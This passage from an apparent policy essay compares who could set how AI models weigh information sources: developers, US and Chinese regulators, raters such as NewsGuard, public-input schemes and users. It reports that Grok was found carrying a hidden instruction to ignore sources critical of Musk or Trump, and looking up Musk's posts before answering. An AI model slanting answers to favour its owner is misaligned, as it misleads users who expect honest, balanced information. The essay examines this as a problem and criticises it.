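Anthropic's rule gives the best result in that case, but only if the model judges evidence well. A model that overrates its own judgement would use the same permission to reject correct official statements. This is a real danger, because most of the models Gürdal and Torul tested were more confident about economics than the economists were.

The companies that build products on these models can change the weights again. OpenAI's objectivity rule is a default that they can override, and in one of its examples a company instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the product's users may not know about the instruction. Askell and colleagues also let companies turn off balanced perspectives, for example in debate practice, but don't let them supply false information that could deceive users.

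Critics of developer control point out that these companies are unelected and have their own interests. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who acted without approval, and the company removed the line. In July, users noticed Grok looking up Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI then told it not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

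Developers can reply that publishing their rules lets outsiders catch such problems, and that dissatisfied customers can leave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also cites a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit instead of revenue. The argument about publishing has some force, since people did catch both of Grok's problems. Competition is a weaker check, because a customer who doesn't know when the bridge opened can't tell that a rival model would have given the right year.

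### Governments

Voters can remove a government, which they can't do to a company, and a government can force every developer to follow the same rules. The United States and China have both used this power over AI, in very different ways.

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for shutting its system down.

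In memo M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, the White House budget office asked suppliers for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of training and test results. Neither text lists approved sources or treats an agency's official position as the truth.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, asked for comments on a draft policy for the whole industry. Under the draft, a company that distorts its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). The draft's premise is that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" when people use AI (quoted in TechFreedom, 2026). The draft follows another executive order, number 14365. Consumer Financial Services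 Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that this order directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to accurate answers. The FTC names Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force companies to advance a state's ideology, so the federal and state governments may want different weights.

A company could comply by disclosing its aims, but according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), it would have to tell users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they would otherwise expect.

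China regulates training data directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require developers to use lawfully obtained data and to improve its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values".

TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024, required developers to check each source before collecting data from it, and to exclude the source if more than 5% of its content was "illegal and unhealthy information". That category includes rumours that disrupt social order, but also material that harms the nation's honour or interests. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over these requirements in November 2025.

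Under the 5% test, a news site with 10,000 articles would get zero weight if 600 of them discussed forbidden subjects, even if all 10,000 were accurate. The model would lose the site's flood statistics along with its political coverage. The rule measures political acceptability much more directly than accuracy. In medicine and some other sensitive fields, however, the document also counts inaccurate content as a risk if it clearly contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding.

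Governments are also parties to many of the disputes that a model has to describe, such as the one over the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. Trump's order does not require a model to repeat that page, but the agency that buys the model also judges whether it is truthful, and a supplier worried about losing the contract might prefer a vague answer.

Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) objects that the FTC's draft would unconstitutionally police speech the administration dislikes. A defender could answer that the draft targets concealment and lets a company keep any slant it admits to. But under the draft, the FTC would still decide which answers count as distorted.

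### Professional raters

Raters such as NewsGuard have less power than a government and fewer conflicts of interest than a developer that wants to protect its owner. They publish their criteria, apply them to thousands of sites, and generally agree with each other. NewsGuard also contacts a site before publishing a criticism and raises the score if the site fixes the problem.

Some low-rated publishers see NewsGuard's ratings as a private blacklist, because advertisers use them to decide where not to advertise. The FTC has taken up a version of that complaint. In May 2025 it demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. Later that year it let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on condition that they did not steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC changed the wording of that condition after the conservative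 broadcaster Newsmax complained, and NewsGuard argues that the final version also stops the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which strongly criticizes the FTC, describes the ratings as opinions that the First Amendment protects. By early October, the dispute had reached a federal appeals court. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused. A company normally has to show harm before a federal court will rule on its complaint.

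The FTC has a legitimate interest in whether competing advertisers secretly agree to boycott a publisher. But a rater's opinion that a site is unreliable is not such an agreement, and a government that can frighten away a rater's customers can influence ratings without issuing them itself. The FTC, a party to this dispute, also proposes to police the accuracy of AI.

A developer could reduce this risk by using the median of several raters. Suppose five raters give a site 78, 80, 82, 84 and 85, and political pressure makes the last one cut its score to 20. The average falls from 81.8 to 68.8, but the median falls only from 82 to 80. The median protects against pressure on one rater, though not against a mistake that all five share.

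### The public

Everyone who relies on a model's answers has a stake in the weights, and ordinary people judged news sites surprisingly well in Pennycook and Rand's study. But it is hard to consult a very large number of people without letting the biggest group outvote everyone else.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a model. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that grouped participants who tended to vote alike. To find statements with broad support, the researchers estimated each group's chance of agreeing with a statement and multiplied those chances together.

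Suppose 80% of participants belong to group A and 20% to group B. If 90% of A and 20% of B support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 60% of each group supports another statement, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. One of the public's principles was that the model should give balanced information reflecting all sides. On a settled factual question, this could lead a model to give an unsupported view more attention than it would under Anthropic's or OpenAI's current rules.

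OpenAI has run a similar exercise called Collective Alignment. OpenAI credits the public's suggestions for several changes in September 2025, including some to the part of its Model Spec on objectivity.

The social network X uses public ratings to judge individual claims. Users of its Community Notes programme write short corrections to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. A program then fits this formula to the ratings:

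predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program learns the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. It attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint and counts mainly what remains as helpfulness. A note normally appears on the post only if its helpfulness score reaches about 0.4.

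In a simplified example that leaves out the first two terms, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1. The 80 all rate a note 1, for helpful, and the 20 all rate it 0. The note's average is 0.8, but the formula fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A second note that averages 0.7 in both groups ranks higher despite its lower overall average, because it gets a helpfulness of 0.7 and a viewpoint of 0.

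Rewarding this kind of agreement makes sense because people on opposite sides are less likely to share a mistake. The notes that appear seem to be accurate on at least one subject. Allen and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA*, checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97.5% entirely correct. But a rule that requires agreement will also hold back true notes when one side rejects them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X was not showing the notes on 209 of them.

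Silence does less damage on a social network than in a chatbot, because X can leave a post without a note, but a model has to respond somehow when someone asks about a disputed election claim. A developer could therefore treat agreement across groups as evidence for a claim, but shouldn't treat the lack of agreement as evidence against it.

### Users

People could also choose their own sources, as Brin and Page suggested for PageRank. In August 2025, Google introduced a setting in the US and India called Preferred Sources, which lets people pick outlets they want to see more often among the top news stories in search results. Google said that by December, people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources and clicked on a site about twice as often after choosing it.

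Letting users set the weights is most defensible where the answer depends on which authority a person accepts. Someone who asks about the rules for a religious fast probably wants the teaching of their own church or mosque, and a developer should not choose another for them. Local knowledge is another reason to let users choose. A resident may know that a small newspaper covers the city council far better than its national reputation suggests.

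People who set their own weights may pick sources that agree with them. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson et al., 2023) reports that people visited more partisan news than Google had shown them. So some people would probably use their settings to narrow what they see.

Letting readers choose the sources would weaken the evidence. If a reader selects only sources that deny a link between smoking and cancer, their agreement doesn't change the odds that the link exists, because the reader would have dropped any source that disagreed. A model that answered confidently from those sources would be treating the reader's opinion as evidence.

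A developer could let users choose which outlets appear first while basing the model's confidence on all the available evidence. A reader who prefers one newspaper would see its report at the top, with a note if the main studies contradict it. Some people would find this patronising, but it limits only what the model asserts, and they could still read whatever they liked.

### When everyone relies on the same weights

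Whoever chooses the weights, a popular model applies them in its answers to hundreds of millions of people. Askell and colleagues point out that nudging so many people towards one view could have an outsized effect on society, and they warn against "a homogenization of views". They also suggest that Claude think of an answer as a policy for everyone who might send the same message.

Suppose a million people ask the same question, and each system has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If they all use one system, there is a 5% chance that all of them get the wrong answer. If they divide evenly among five systems with independent errors, the expected number of misled people is the same, 50,000. But the chance that most of the million are misled, which requires at least three systems to fail, is only about 0.12%. There is a 23% chance that at least one system fails, so mistakes are more frequent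 but usually affect fewer people. People who compare answers can also notice that something is wrong, which they can't do if every answer comes from the same system.

One system can still be better than five if it is more accurate. If it is wrong 2% of the time and the five are each wrong 5% of the time, it misleads on average 20,000 people in a million instead of 50,000. Its developer can also correct a known mistake for everyone at once. The argument for having several systems is strongest on questions where nobody can yet tell which system is best, and where a mistake affecting everyone would be much worse than mistakes that each affect only some people.

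Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the errors of five systems had a correlation of 0.6, the formula for overlapping sources would count them as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent systems. Useful variety would require different training text, search indexes and judgments about which sources to trust, which rebranding the same model doesn't provide.

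### Disclosure and appeals

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and both the White House guidance and the FTC's draft rely on it. It can expose an instruction like the one that protected Musk and Trump. But a general notice that a system "prioritises certain values" could satisfy a regulator without showing readers which answers those values had changed.

Published rules also don't reveal what a model has learned, and Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that asking the model isn't reliable either. Developers would reveal more by publishing test results, such as how often an answer changes when the same claim comes from a ministry, a newspaper or an unknown blog. Outsiders could repeat the tests after each update. Developers can fairly keep some details secret, because an exact formula would help spammers, as link counts once did, but that doesn't justify hiding the results.

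An appeal procedure would help people who know that a particular weight is wrong. Wikipedia's public noticeboard is one example. When a social network removes someone's post, the European Union's Digital Services Act gives that person a right to reasons, a complaint procedure and access to an outside dispute body. Users of US federal AI systems now get a way to report bad answers, but reporting one doesn't entitle them to a reasoned decision.

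The first obstacle to an appeal is that a source may never find out it was excluded from a language model's training data. A newspaper can see when a social network removes its post, but not when a quality filter discards its archive. Developers could let publishers check whether a filter had excluded their sites and why. They would also need to decide appeals on evidence of accuracy, or the best-funded publishers would win by filing the most complaints.

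Even a successful appeal might only partly fix the problem. If the three historians sent a developer the inspector's certificate for the bridge, the developer could correct its search system that day, and answers based on retrieved pages would change to 1933. But until the developer retrained the model, it could still give the wrong year it had learned from forty blogs and the city's website whenever it answered without searching.
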